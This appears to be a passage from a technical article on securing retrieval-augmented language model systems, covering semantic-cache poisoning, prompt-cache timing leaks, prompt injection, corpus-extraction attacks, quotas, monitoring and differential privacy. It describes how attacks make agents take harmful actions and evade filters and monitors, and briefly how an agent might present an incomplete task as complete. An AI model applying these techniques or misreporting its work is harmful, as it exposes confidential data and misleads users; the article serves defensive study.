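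Conventional hash functions, which turn data into short keys, resist collisions through the avalanche effect, in which changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the key. Similar inputs get unrelated keys, so knowing one key doesn't help anyone find another input that matches it. A semantic cache, however, must give similar questions nearby keys, such as "How much can I claim for a hotel in Lyon?" and "What's the hotel limit in Lyon?", or it would hardly ever reuse an answer. Because a small change in wording then moves the key only a little, matching keys are much easier to find. Raising τ makes collisions harder, but the cache then rejects more genuine paraphrases.

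Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the share of wrong matches. If a stored answer is correct for a share c of all questions and the cache returns it for a share h, at least 1 − c/h of the matches are wrong. For example, if the answer is correct for 5% of questions but the cache returns it for 10%, at least half the matches are wrong. The bound is uninformative (zero or negative) for a stricter cache, where h is no larger than c, so the case against stricter caches depends on the experiments.

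Those experiments used 50 ordinary questions and 4,185 malicious prompts. Across two kinds of cache, the victim's question matched the planted entry about 86% of the time, and never without an attack. Hit rates were 81% on Amazon Bedrock and 88% on Microsoft Azure. Keeping the embedding model secret would not have been enough to stop the attacks, since those prepared on a different model still succeeded in 50% to 87% of cases.

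The damage was greater for agents, whose caches store tool calls and their results. The hit rate was 90.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In one demonstration, a user asked a trading assistant about market news, and the assistant placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

### Separate caches and what they cost

Adding a secret string to every key lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, which leaves it above 60%. A more reliable defence is to reuse an answer only for the person who first received it. For a user u with a question whose key is k, Zhang and colleagues give this rule:

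reuse entry i only if uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

An attacker can then plant answers only for themselves. The disadvantage is that the system reuses fewer answers, although Zhang and colleagues argue this without measuring it. For example, suppose the manufacturer has four departments of 25 employees, and each employee asks the hotel question twice while the stored answer is still valid.

| Who shares a cache | Answers generated | Answers reused | Who could plant an answer for an engineer |
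|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1 | 199 | Any employee |
| Each department | 4 | 196 | Another engineer |
| Nobody | 100 | 100 | Nobody else |

If everyone asked only once, the per-user caches would reuse nothing, while the department caches would still reuse 96 of 100 answers. But department caches, like department indexes, can't keep a confidential file from colleagues in the same department. A safer rule is to let people share a cache only if their permissions are identical, and to start a new cache when those permissions change.

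### Checking the answer as well as the question

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) is designed to keep the savings of a shared cache while making collisions harmless. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a new answer (a token is a word or part of a word). If this opening is close in meaning to the opening of the stored answer, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the main model writes a new one, and it can keep the draft tokens that it accepts.

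This works because the attacker has full control over their own question but much less over the answer, which must differ from the correct one to do any harm. Liang and colleagues prove that the check detects a collision attack with a probability of at least 1 − p₂, where p₂ is the highest chance that two clearly different texts pass as a match. In their tests, p₂ was zero. The proof makes two assumptions:

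- *Semantic separability*: the harmful answer is far from the correct one in meaning. This held for more than 95% of the attack answers they measured.
- *Prefix coherency*: if two answers differ, their openings differ too. Formally, d(y_k, y\*_k) > ε^(k_min − k) · d(y, y\*), where d is the distance in meaning, y and y\* are the correct and harmful answers, y_k and y\*_k are their first k tokens, k_min is the length of the shorter answer, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

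The guarantee applies when k > k_min − ⌊log_ε C⌋, where C, also between 0 and 1, describes how far apart the answers are. Longer answers may therefore need longer openings. For example, with ε = 0.99 and C = 0.8, a 200-token answer would need an opening of at least 179 tokens. The constants may be more favourable in practice, but the tests provide little evidence about long answers. The median length of the shorter answer was 20 tokens, so in more than half the pairs the "opening" contained at least one complete answer.

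Within those limits, the defence cut the hit rate for the two main attacks from between 79% and 95% to between 0% and 4%. With the default models, the cache still reused answers for 93% of harmless paraphrases, down from 100%. An attacker who knew about the defence got past it in 4 of 200 attempts with one attack and in none of 200 with the other. The check took 68.6 milliseconds, and Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache kept 73% to 97% of its computing savings.

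The greatest vulnerability is to attacks in which the answer starts correctly and turns harmful later. These attacks succeeded in 17% of attempts, though the harmful part often contradicted the correct part before it, which might alert a careful reader.

LaCache would save less in a RAG system than in its tests, which involved no retrieval. The small model can't write a useful opening about the company's hotel limit until it has been given the travel policy, so the search must run before the cache can return anything. LaCache also doesn't check permissions. If a stored answer begins with the shared hotel limit and then mentions finance's secret plan to cut travel, the openings match and the engineer gets the whole answer. LaCache is best used as an extra defence among people who already have the same permissions.

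### What a fast reply can reveal

Before answering, a language model computes internal values for every token in the prompt. A service can store these in a key-value cache, also called a prompt cache, and reuse them when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. Reuse doesn't change the model's answer, but the first word arrives sooner. If customers share this cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

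In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that repeated most of another account's text with times for random prompts. They found prompt caching at eight providers, and at seven of them customers in different organisations shared a cache. OpenAI and Microsoft Azure were among the seven, in both cases for an embedding model. This matters for RAG because companies send whole documents through such models when adding them to the system.

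The leak was real but limited. Average precision, which measures how well the timings separated matches from other prompts, was mostly around 0.8, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It fell to the level of guessing for very short prompts, so a brief question is hard to detect. Gu and colleagues also could not reconstruct unknown prompts in practice, because one wrong token breaks the match and each attempt puts the attacker's own text into the cache, which spoils later measurements. Standard forms are a more realistic risk, since someone who knows the wording of the company's disciplinary letter might try it with different employees' names.

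After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

A semantic cache probably leaks more through timing. A match skips the model entirely, so the difference in speed is larger, and the attacker needs only a similar question rather than the exact text. Gu and colleagues expected semantic caches to be vulnerable but did not test them. LaCache doesn't address timing leaks. Giving each user a separate cache prevents both collisions and timing leaks between users.

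### Choosing the scope of the prompt cache

The large providers now keep different customers' prompt caches apart. OpenAI does not share them between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between Azure subscriptions. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, organisations never share caches, and most platforms also separate them by workspace within an organisation. However, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud separate caches for Anthropic's models only by organisation.

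These rules protect the pump manufacturer from other companies, but not its departments from each other. Finance, engineering and the public help page may all reach the model through one company account, and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* confirms that members of an organisation can share a cache. In its current guide, OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits possible prompts to see which are already in the cache, and advises developers to give each customer or user a separate cache key. The application should also remove the cache statistics that many providers attach to a response, since these would reveal a match without the need to measure response times.

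Separate caches cost more because each one has to store the same instructions. On most of OpenAI's recent models, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price and reading it costs 0.1 times. Suppose 100 requests arrive within half an hour, all beginning with the same long instructions. The first request to use each cache writes the instructions to it, and every later request reads them from there. If processing the instructions once at the normal price costs 1 unit, the totals are as follows:

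| Scope of the cache | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cache | 1.25 + 99 × 0.1 | 11.15 |
| One for each of four departments | 4 × 1.25 + 96 × 0.1 | 14.60 |
| One for each of 100 users | 100 × 1.25 | 125.00 |
| No cache | 100 × 1 | 100.00 |

Separating the departments raises this cost by about 31%, still far below the cost without a cache. Separating 100 people who each ask one question costs more than using no cache. Gu and colleagues expected per-user caches to keep much of the benefit because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. That is reasonable for unrelated customers, but all users of one RAG assistant share the developers' instructions.

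Separating users' caches has a similar effect on latency. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that a match can shorten the wait for the first word by up to 80%. At 80%, a reply that starts after 0.4 seconds with a match would start after 2 seconds without one. If each department has its own cache, only the first request in each department has the longer wait, until the stored text expires. A provider could also hide matches by delaying those replies until they are as slow as the others. Users would then lose the faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time.

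Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by caching only the text that everyone may see. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers mark where the cached part of a prompt ends. If it ends right after the shared instructions, the retrieved passages and the question are not cached. Someone who gets a fast reply then learns only that somebody has used the assistant recently.

### Conversations, memory and logs

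To continue a conversation, the application usually sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new question, so a retrieved passage can stay in the prompt after the user loses access to its source. For example, if an analyst in human resources retrieves a disciplinary file and then transfers to sales, the search no longer returns the file, but the old conversation still contains it and the analyst can ask for a summary.

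The system therefore has to check permissions on every turn, for the conversation history as well as for new searches. Otherwise the model could paraphrase material in the history that the user is no longer allowed to see. The system can record which documents each answer used. If the user loses access to one of them, the system removes that document's passages from the history, along with every answer or summary based on them. The same applies to results from other software, such as a list of salaries from the payroll program.

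Long-term memory, which stores facts from one conversation for use in later ones, adds the risk of contamination. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) reviews the security of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and describes how malicious text can persist across tools, sessions and agents through shared files. If the assistant stores a false pressure rating from a supplier's data sheet, deleting the data sheet won't remove the memory. Each memory therefore needs the same metadata as a document.

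Developers often leave logs out of these controls because they treat logs as technical data. Logs may contain full questions, retrieved passages and answers, and support staff from several departments may be able to read them. Companies still need records to investigate incidents. Recording document identifiers instead of the text keeps most of the evidence while storing much less confidential material. Any text that remains needs the same permissions as its source.

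### Deleting a session after use

Sessions should also expire, and their data should be deleted so that it cannot leak later. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that gives each department its own model instance. It deletes uploaded documents, temporary embeddings and the conversation when a session times out or the user closes it.

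For public AI services, where the company can't control deletion, they propose encrypting documents with a temporary key:

K_t = H(seed ‖ T_valid ‖ contextID)

Here H is a hash function, the seed is a secret value, T_valid is the permitted time window and contextID identifies the session. The paper states that nobody can recompute the key after the window closes. But the formula gives the same key whenever someone enters the same values, so expiry depends on deleting the seed. The model also needs readable text to answer a question. If the provider logs that text, encrypting the original document doesn't protect the logged copy.

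Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.75% for deletion, based on four tests.

| Test | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting local files despite software crashes | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Deleting server data despite network or server failures | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Preventing screen capture | Assumed | 50% |
| Starting deletion on time | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The average is not very meaningful because it gives each test equal weight and includes an assumed figure for screen capture, which deleting files cannot prevent. The three measured tests together succeeded in 61 of 70 attempts, or 87%. They deliberately covered difficult conditions, so normal use may go better. The figures count leftover data and missed timers, not whether the model could still reveal deleted material when asked.

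The application sent its deletion request to the server only once, so the data stayed there if the connection dropped at that moment. A server that deletes each session on its own schedule would not depend on the user's device. In a separate test of log files, 2 of 20 entries visible to a department contained leaked data, even though each department had its own model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues leave the extra risks of RAG, including those from retrieval caches and vector databases, to future work. A company would also have to consider the provider's prompt cache. Microsoft can keep cached text for up to 24 hours in its extended mode, so data may remain there after the application has reported a session as deleted.

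### Keeping the question away from the model that writes the answer

Another way to protect users from each other is to limit what a question can make the model write. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) splits the work between two components. A highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages. A summariser then turns these passages into an answer without seeing the question, so it has to infer from the passages what the user probably wanted to know.

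Ordinary software enforces the boundary between them by accepting only exact, continuous, non-overlapping extracts above a minimum length. A user might get the highlighter to pick out single words that form a new sentence, but a minimum of five words makes this very difficult.

Cherubin and Paverd show mathematically how much this reduces the attacker's options. A document of N tokens contains at most K × N continuous extracts of up to K tokens, so with N = 1,000 and K = 100 there are at most 100,000. If the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, an attacker who can write any 100-token prompt has about 10⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. The proof counts possible outputs and doesn't measure their harm, so even a single passage in the documents could still be dangerous. But a company can search its own documents for such passages, while it can't check every possible question.

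In a test with 1,028 attack prompts that had worked elsewhere, 81% made an ordinary RAG system call an email tool without permission. None succeeded against the two-part design. Attempts to manipulate the highlighter alone still succeeded 93% of the time, so the protection comes from the boundary between the components.

This separation would also make a shared semantic cache safer. An attacker could no longer make the model write an arbitrary harmful answer for the cache to store, though a cache collision could still give someone a genuine answer to a different question.

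The main drawback is speed. An ordinary RAG system took 0.78 seconds per question, while the two-part versions took between 1.68 and 8.66 seconds. The slowest version was also among the most accurate, with 95% correct answers on one set of questions, against 94% for ordinary RAG. But it identified only 1% of the questions that the documents could not answer, compared with 24% for ordinary RAG. The summariser also can't do calculations that depend on the question. If the engineer asks what three nights in Lyon may cost, the summariser has the limit of €140 a night but not the number of nights, so it can't calculate the total.

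Cherubin and Paverd assume that every document is trustworthy, so the design does not protect against a poisoned data sheet from a supplier. They also leave extraction attacks out of scope, although the highlighter copies passages word for word and a user can keep asking for different ones.

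## Limiting how much can be retrieved

Permission checks and separate caches don't stop an engineer from copying all 10,000 chunks of the engineering archive, because the engineer is allowed to see every answer. The company can only limit how much each person takes and watch for unusual use. How well these measures work depends largely on what the system counts.

### What to count

A RAG system can cap at least five quantities, and each cap leaves a different gap.

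| Quantity | What a cap achieves | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Prevents one user from overloading the service | Slow copying over days |
| Chunks per query (k) | Reduces what one answer can reveal | Copying through many queries |
| Tokens returned | Prevents long word-for-word copies | Short facts and paraphrases |
| Distinct documents per user over days | Limits the share of the corpus one account can reach | Theft of a few valuable documents |
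| Searches per agent task | Stops loops and tasks that grow too broad | Many small tasks |

Only the cap on distinct documents directly limits the share of the corpus that a user can copy. If an account can receive at most M different chunks in 30 days from a corpus of N chunks, it can get at most M/N of the corpus in that time, however well the user chooses the questions. With M = 500 and N = 10,000, the maximum is 5%. Repeated chunks don't count against the cap, which helps honest engineers, who often go back to the same manuals.

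The system should count every chunk that enters the prompt, even if the answer doesn't quote it, as well as the chunks used to produce a cached answer. The resulting record shows what each employee has been reading, so it needs the same protection as other logs.

An account that stays within this cap by taking 5% every month can still copy the whole archive in 20 months, and a thief may want only the 50 most valuable designs. A company can respond by counting each sensitive document as ten ordinary ones toward the cap.

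### How a token bucket works

The token bucket is a common algorithm for limiting requests. Its tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads, so "credits" is a clearer word for them. Each user has a bucket that holds up to B credits and refills at a rate of r credits per second. When a request that costs c credits arrives, the server takes these steps:

1. It works out how many seconds, Δt, have passed since it last updated the bucket.
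2. It adds the credits for that time to the current balance b, up to the maximum: b ← min(B, b + r·Δt).
3. If b is at least c, it subtracts c and accepts the request.
4. Otherwise it rejects the request or holds it for (c − b)/r seconds, until the bucket contains enough credits.

Suppose the bucket holds B = 10 credits and refills at a rate r of one credit every six seconds, and each request uses one credit. An engineer can ask ten questions at once and then one every six seconds. Over any period T, the engineer can use at most B + rT credits, or 10 + 14,400 = 14,410 requests in a day. At five chunks per request, that is 72,050 chunks, seven times the size of the archive.

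A request limit controls the load on the server but hardly limits the data taken, because a request uses one credit whether it returns five new chunks or five that the user has already seen. The same token bucket algorithm can limit data if a request instead uses one credit for each chunk that the user has not received in the past 30 days. For example, a bucket that holds 100 credits and gains 15 a day allows at most 550 new chunks in 30 days. The server can count the new chunks only after the search, so it has to check the bucket between the search and prompt assembly.

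### How long copying takes

A simple model gives a rough idea of how fast an attacker could copy a corpus. Suppose each query returns k chunks drawn at random from N. One query misses a particular chunk with probability 1 − k/N, and q independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q. The expected share of the corpus that the attacker has seen is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − k/N)^q

For the archive, with N = 10,000 and k = 5, the results are as follows.

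| Queries | Expected coverage | Time at 100 queries a day | Time at 10 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 39% | 10 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 2,000 | 63% | 20 days | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 4,600 | 90% | 46 days | 7 hours 40 minutes |

Coverage grows more slowly over time because later queries return more chunks the attacker already has. An attacker who never got the same chunk twice would need only N/k = 2,000 queries to retrieve the whole archive.

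In real searches, some chunks match many questions and others match hardly any, so chunks aren't drawn at random. If pᵢ is the chance that a query returns chunk i, expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^q over all chunks. For a given average pᵢ, uneven chances always lower expected coverage. Suppose half the archive has a chance of 0.0009 per query and the other half 0.0001. The average is still 0.0005, but 4,600 queries now cover about 68% of the archive instead of 90%. They reach almost all of the first half and little more than a third of the second.

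Attackers can compensate by steering each question towards material they haven't seen, while honest users' questions cluster around their current work. The formula is therefore a reasonable starting point for setting a quota, but measured attacks are better evidence of the risk.

### What attacks have recovered

The early studies used a few hundred queries, each explicitly telling the model to repeat the retrieved text. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sent 250 such prompts to a system with 500,000 Enron emails. With GPT-3.5, the prompts retrieved 452 different emails and produced 208 outputs that closely matched stored text. Those 208 outputs are a serious privacy breach but amount to only about 0.04% of the corpus.

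In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked custom versions of ChatGPT that contained uploaded files. With 100 queries, they copied 41% of a 77,000-word book but only 3% of a collection of 1,569,000 words. These are about 32,000 and 47,000 words, so the amount taken per query was fairly similar, and the size of the corpus explains most of the difference in percentages.

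Two studies from 2026 used more queries and chose them better. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, tested RAGCrawler, an attack that sends ordinary-looking questions. It maps the people, things and relationships mentioned in the answers and looks for gaps in the map. If most products on the map have a known repair and one doesn't, it next sends a question about that product's repair. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, made new queries by altering chunks they had already stolen, so that each query retrieved text from a different part of the corpus, and added an instruction to copy the results.

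| Study | Corpus | Queries | Share recovered | Ordinary-looking queries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 500,000 emails | 250 | About 0.04% | No |
| Qi, Zhang and colleagues | 77,000 words | 100 | 41% | No |
| Qi, Zhang and colleagues | 1,569,000 words | 100 | 3% | No |
| Yao and colleagues | 1,000 documents, four data sets | 1,000 | 67% on average | Yes |
| Coşğun and colleagues | 1,000 documents, three data sets | 2,000 | 69–79% | No |
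| Coşğun and colleagues | 1,000 documents, two data sets | 1,000 | 92% and 97% | No |

The shares don't all measure the same thing. Yao and colleagues count a document as covered if the search retrieved it, even when the answer revealed only part of it. Coşğun and colleagues require the stolen text to reach 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. Partial copies can still be useful, since the substitute assistants that Yao and colleagues built from answers stolen with RAGCrawler answered 38% to 53% of the test questions.

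The measured attacks were much slower than random draws. Yao and colleagues retrieved ten documents per query, so the formula predicts that 1,000 queries would cover nearly all of a 1,000-document corpus. RAGCrawler covered 67%. Random draws would need about 120 queries to reach 70% coverage, whereas RAGCrawler needed 568 on medical dialogues and 4,040 on COVID-19 research, or 5 to 34 times as many. If the same factors applied to the engineering archive, reaching 70% at 100 queries a day would take between four months and more than two years. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the factors hold for a corpus ten times larger.

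The search method also matters. When Yao and colleagues changed the embedding model, coverage of the COVID-19 collection rose from 49% to 77%, while coverage of the medical dialogues fell from 81% to 73%. A company therefore can't rely on another company's tests to set a safe quota.

For planning, the number of new chunks per query is more useful than a percentage. Coşğun and colleagues needed an average of 1.03 to 2.92 queries per new chunk over whole attacks. They extracted the first half of a corpus in 208 to 997 queries, getting roughly 0.5 to 2.4 new chunks per query. At that rate, an attacker making 100 queries a day would get 50 to 240 new chunks a day. A cap of 500 chunks per 30 days would stop the attacker after two to ten days.

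Price does little to deter attackers. Yao and colleagues cite a commercial search service that charges $20 per 1,000 requests, and RAGCrawler's own model cost at most $0.53 per corpus.

### Smaller answers

Reducing k, the number of chunks retrieved per query, limits how much an attacker can get from each query. On the COVID-19 collection, Yao and colleagues covered about 28% of the documents with k = 5 and over 60% with k = 20. Zeng and colleagues found a weaker effect on copied text. When they raised k from 1 to 4, one model retrieved almost four times as many emails, but closely matching outputs rose only from 79 to 127. The 2024 models had trouble repeating several passages at once, though current ones probably have less trouble. A small k can also make honest users miss an answer, for example when k is 5 and the answer is in the sixth chunk.

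Capping the length of answers limits word-for-word copying. Qi, Zhang and colleagues obtained over 300 words per query from the book. If each answer had stopped at 100 words, 100 queries could have copied at most 13% of it. Most answers about hotel limits or pump settings need far fewer than 100 words, although a contract summary may need more. The cap does little to stop an attacker who collects facts through short, paraphrased answers.

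Another option is to summarise the retrieved passages before the main model sees them. In tests by Zeng and colleagues on medical dialogues, this cut the number of copied passages from 117 to 51. But the assistant's ROUGE-L score against real doctors' answers fell from 0.39 to 0.13, close to the 0.10 it scored without retrieval. The score exaggerates the loss somewhat, because a correct answer in different words also scores low. Zeng and colleagues' results show that summarisation caused the drop in ROUGE-L, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to a similarity threshold.

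A company can also rewrite the whole corpus before indexing it, so that the index never contains the original wording. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found this the most effective way to reduce what the model reproduced. They estimated that rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Rewriting could also introduce errors, which would be dangerous in a table of pressure ratings.

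### Similarity thresholds

With a similarity threshold, a random probe may return nothing instead of the usual k chunks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on medical dialogues by setting a maximum distance between embeddings, where a smaller maximum is stricter. They compared random probes with targeted questions about named diseases.

| Maximum distance | Passages copied by random probes | Passages copied by targeted questions | ROUGE-L for normal use |
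|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 157 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 158 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 156 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 87 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A threshold of 0.6 almost eliminated random copying with little effect on normal use, but it had no real effect on targeted questions, because they resemble the stored dialogues as closely as an honest patient's questions would. Only the strictest setting stopped them, and it lowered the quality score by 30%. The loss of quality may be greater in practice, because the test used held-out dialogues written in the same style as the stored ones. A hurried engineer's query, such as "Lyon hotel max?", may be much less similar to the wording of the travel policy.

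The benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues shows the same pattern with newer attacks. They used cosine similarity, where a higher threshold is stricter. A threshold of 0.3 clearly weakened attacks that used random or artificial text, which scored around 0.2. Two attacks that used natural language scored around 0.4 and mostly got through. Thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 stopped nearly all extraction, but also made the search miss many more of the documents that honest users needed.

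Thresholds therefore protect against crude attacks with little overhead. Developers have to set them using real questions from their own users, because different embedding models produce different ranges of scores.

### Attacks that need only a few questions

Quotas work best against someone who wants the whole corpus, but a targeted attack may need only a few prompts. In a targeted attack by Zeng and colleagues, 250 prompts extracted 148 medical dialogues about chosen diseases, or about 0.6 per prompt. At that rate, an attacker could get around six patients' dialogues with ten questions, and a limit of 100 questions a day would not slow them down.

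Membership inference may need even fewer questions, because the attacker only wants to know whether a document is in the collection. An attacker who knows some details of a document can ask several questions that only this document would answer, and check whether the assistant can answer them. *Riddle Me This!* by Naseh and colleagues (2025) describes a stealthy attack of this type. The attacker may look like an ordinary user interested in one subject, and the answers can all come from the same document, so a cap on distinct documents does little to stop the attack.

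A cap low enough to prevent this would make the assistant useless, because if five well-chosen questions are enough, the company would have to allow fewer than five. Checking permissions before the search is a better way to protect anything the user isn't allowed to read. For documents that many users may search but whose presence is itself sensitive, such as patient records in a medical assistant, the system can add noise when it selects passages and keep an ε budget.

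### Detecting unusual sequences

Many systems check each question for signs of an attack. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, a language model that judged the intent of each query blocked most attacks that openly asked the system to copy its sources, but it failed against natural-sounding questions. When Yao and colleagues ran a similar check on RAGCrawler, it flagged only 1.07% of the queries. These checks can also miss attacks in other languages. In a study that Liu and colleagues summarise, a filter blocked English extraction prompts, but leakage was still 7.5% for prompts in Arabic and 17.5% for prompts in Swahili.

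General safety filters perform worse, even against obvious attacks. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that detects unsafe content, to screen the inputs and outputs of their five test systems. It blocked between 1% and 41% of their queries, but they still recovered 51% to 96% of each corpus. Recovery fell only from 69% to 51% on the system with the most blocked queries. The filter blocked individual queries but didn't stop the same account from sending more. Suspending an account after 20 blocked queries would have ended that attack after about 50 attempts. The same rule would never have taken effect on the system where the filter blocked only 12 of 1,000 queries.

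Rewriting the question before the search can even help the attacker. Developers use this step to clarify questions and remove hostile instructions. When Yao and colleagues added it, RAGCrawler's average coverage rose from 69% to 74% because clearer questions retrieved more relevant documents. An older attack's coverage rose from 15% to 58% because the rewriting removed the suspicious instructions that had made its queries fail.

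Looking at the whole sequence is more promising. Each RAGCrawler question is harmless on its own, and the attack becomes visible only in how the questions spread across the corpus. A monitor could track several signals for each user:

- how many of the retrieved documents are new to that user
- how many unrelated subjects the questions cover
- how rarely the user rephrases or returns to an earlier question
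- how often filters block the user's requests

The third signal may be useful because RAGCrawler and SNAPRAG both discard queries too similar to earlier ones, while honest users often repeat themselves, especially when the first answer doesn't help.

The benchmark gives some idea of the first signal. Qi, Sahu and colleagues measured the number of different documents as a share of all the passages retrieved. The share was 61% for the most efficient attack, which used artificial text, and 25% for an attack that used natural questions. An honest new employee exploring the archive might well reach 25%, so a monitor would have trouble distinguishing that employee from the second attack.

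Attackers can also make their queries look normal by repeating questions and staying on one subject for a day. But if half the queries are decoys, the attack takes twice as long, which makes a cap on distinct documents more effective. Yao and colleagues recommend analysing query sequences but did not test how accurately this detects their attack.

The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of users each week, a company with 100 employees has one case to investigate, while a public help page with 50,000 weekly users has 500. A sensible first response to an alarm is to lower k, shorten the answers or ask the user to log in again, with a person involved only if the pattern continues.

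### Setting limits for agents

Agents make these quotas harder to set because one request can lead to dozens of searches. If the engineer asks an agent to compare the warranty terms of twelve suppliers, the agent may search for each supplier's contract, open several attachments and repeat searches that failed. With a simple monitor, this activity is hard to distinguish from extraction.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that when a user sends a query to an agent, the agent first chooses a tool and then writes the search request itself. This makes an attack less predictable, since the agent may choose another tool or word the search badly. But it also means that a limit on user messages does little to control how much data the agent retrieves. The search service therefore has to enforce the limit and count each search toward the quota of the person who gave the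 task. Otherwise a user could avoid a personal quota by starting several agents. It is harder to stop one person from avoiding the quota by using several accounts.

Counting searches alone is misleading even without agents, because some RAG systems turn every question into three differently worded searches and merge the results. Counting the new chunks that enter the prompt against the retrieval limit treats these systems fairly.

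A company can base its limits on its own records. Suppose a trial of 1,000 legitimate tasks shows that 99% need no more than 38 searches. A cap of 40 would interrupt at most about ten of those tasks. When an agent reaches the cap, it should stop and report what it has found, and the user can approve another 20 searches. Stopping the searches without telling the user is more dangerous, because the agent might compare only eight of twelve contracts and present the result as complete.

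For large tasks, limiting the scope works better than raising the quota. The engineer could give the agent access to only the folder with the twelve contracts and let it search there as often as it needs. Then neither a mistake nor a hostile instruction in a document could make it collect the rest of the archive. An agent with a general allowance of 600 new chunks a day could copy all 10,000 chunks in 17 days.

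Limits on searches also prevent runaway costs. At $20 per 1,000 requests, an agent stuck in a loop that runs two searches a second would spend about $6,900 over a weekend, excluding model charges. A cap of 50 searches per task would limit the search bill to $1. Developers can also add a time limit and stop the agent if it sends the same search several times in a row.

If one spending cap covers the whole company, a visitor to the public help page can use it up by asking thousands of questions and leave staff without their own assistant. Each tenant therefore needs its own budget, with a separate one for public users.

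## Privacy budgets and the problem of several accounts

A quota on new chunks counts every chunk the same, although confirming that one disciplinary file exists can be a worse leak than releasing a hundred pages of pump manuals. Differential privacy instead measures how much the system's output depends on any single document, and the system can ration that amount as a privacy budget.

### Measuring what an answer reveals

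A company might let managers ask the assistant about disciplinary cases in general but not about individuals. Suppose a manager asks for the most common reasons for a warning. If the assistant would give each possible answer with nearly the same probability whether or not the corpus contained Ms Martin's file, the manager learns little from the answer about whether the file exists. With 200 files, lateness probably comes first either way. When two reasons are almost tied, some added randomness hides the effect of one file.

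Formally, a system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 0.1, one document can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 with ε = 1 and about 22,000 with ε = 10. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding that factor, such as one in a million. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a document is in the corpus can become at most 73% sure with ε = 1, but 99.995% sure with ε = 10.

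### Adding noise before the selection

One way to apply this to retrieval is to add random noise to every similarity score:

s̃ᵢ = sim(q, dᵢ) + Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

The system then picks the k highest noisy scores. This step can't weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the noisy scores. The same is true of any later step that doesn't use the private data again, a property called post-processing.

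The order in which a system selects results and adds noise affects privacy. Suppose Ms Martin's file ranks third for a question and the system returns five results. If the system selects first and adds noise afterwards, the file appears whenever it exists, so the results show whether it does. As Burnat (2026) points out in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, noise on the five selected scores can't hide this, because the selection already reveals the true ranking.

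The noise can remove most of the benefit of retrieval. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) sets it at σ = 2√(2 ln(2/δ))/ε. The first 2 is there because replacing a document can move its score from −1 to 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.9, roughly five times the range of possible scores, so the selection is close to random. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, one model answered 60.9% correctly with ordinary retrieval, 39.7% with this noise and 40.2% with no retrieval. In the best private result that Razeghi and Rahimi highlight, at ε = 10, retrieval added 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.7 without noise.

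They used public text because the noise hides how private documents affect the ranking but doesn't hide what those documents contain. Once the model reads a private chunk, protecting the answer requires another mechanism.

### Spending the budget over many questions

Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and composition is the rule for adding up the total. In the simplest version, T answers that each use ε_q add up to T·ε_q, so 100 answers at ε = 10 bring the total to 1,000.

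Small amounts add up more slowly, because some noisy answers point towards a document's presence and others away from it. Under advanced composition, m answers at ε₀ each cost

ε′ = √(2m ln(1/δ′)) · ε₀ + m · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1)

where δ′ is an additional allowance. For 10,000 questions at ε₀ = 0.001 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 0.54, whereas the simple sum is 10.

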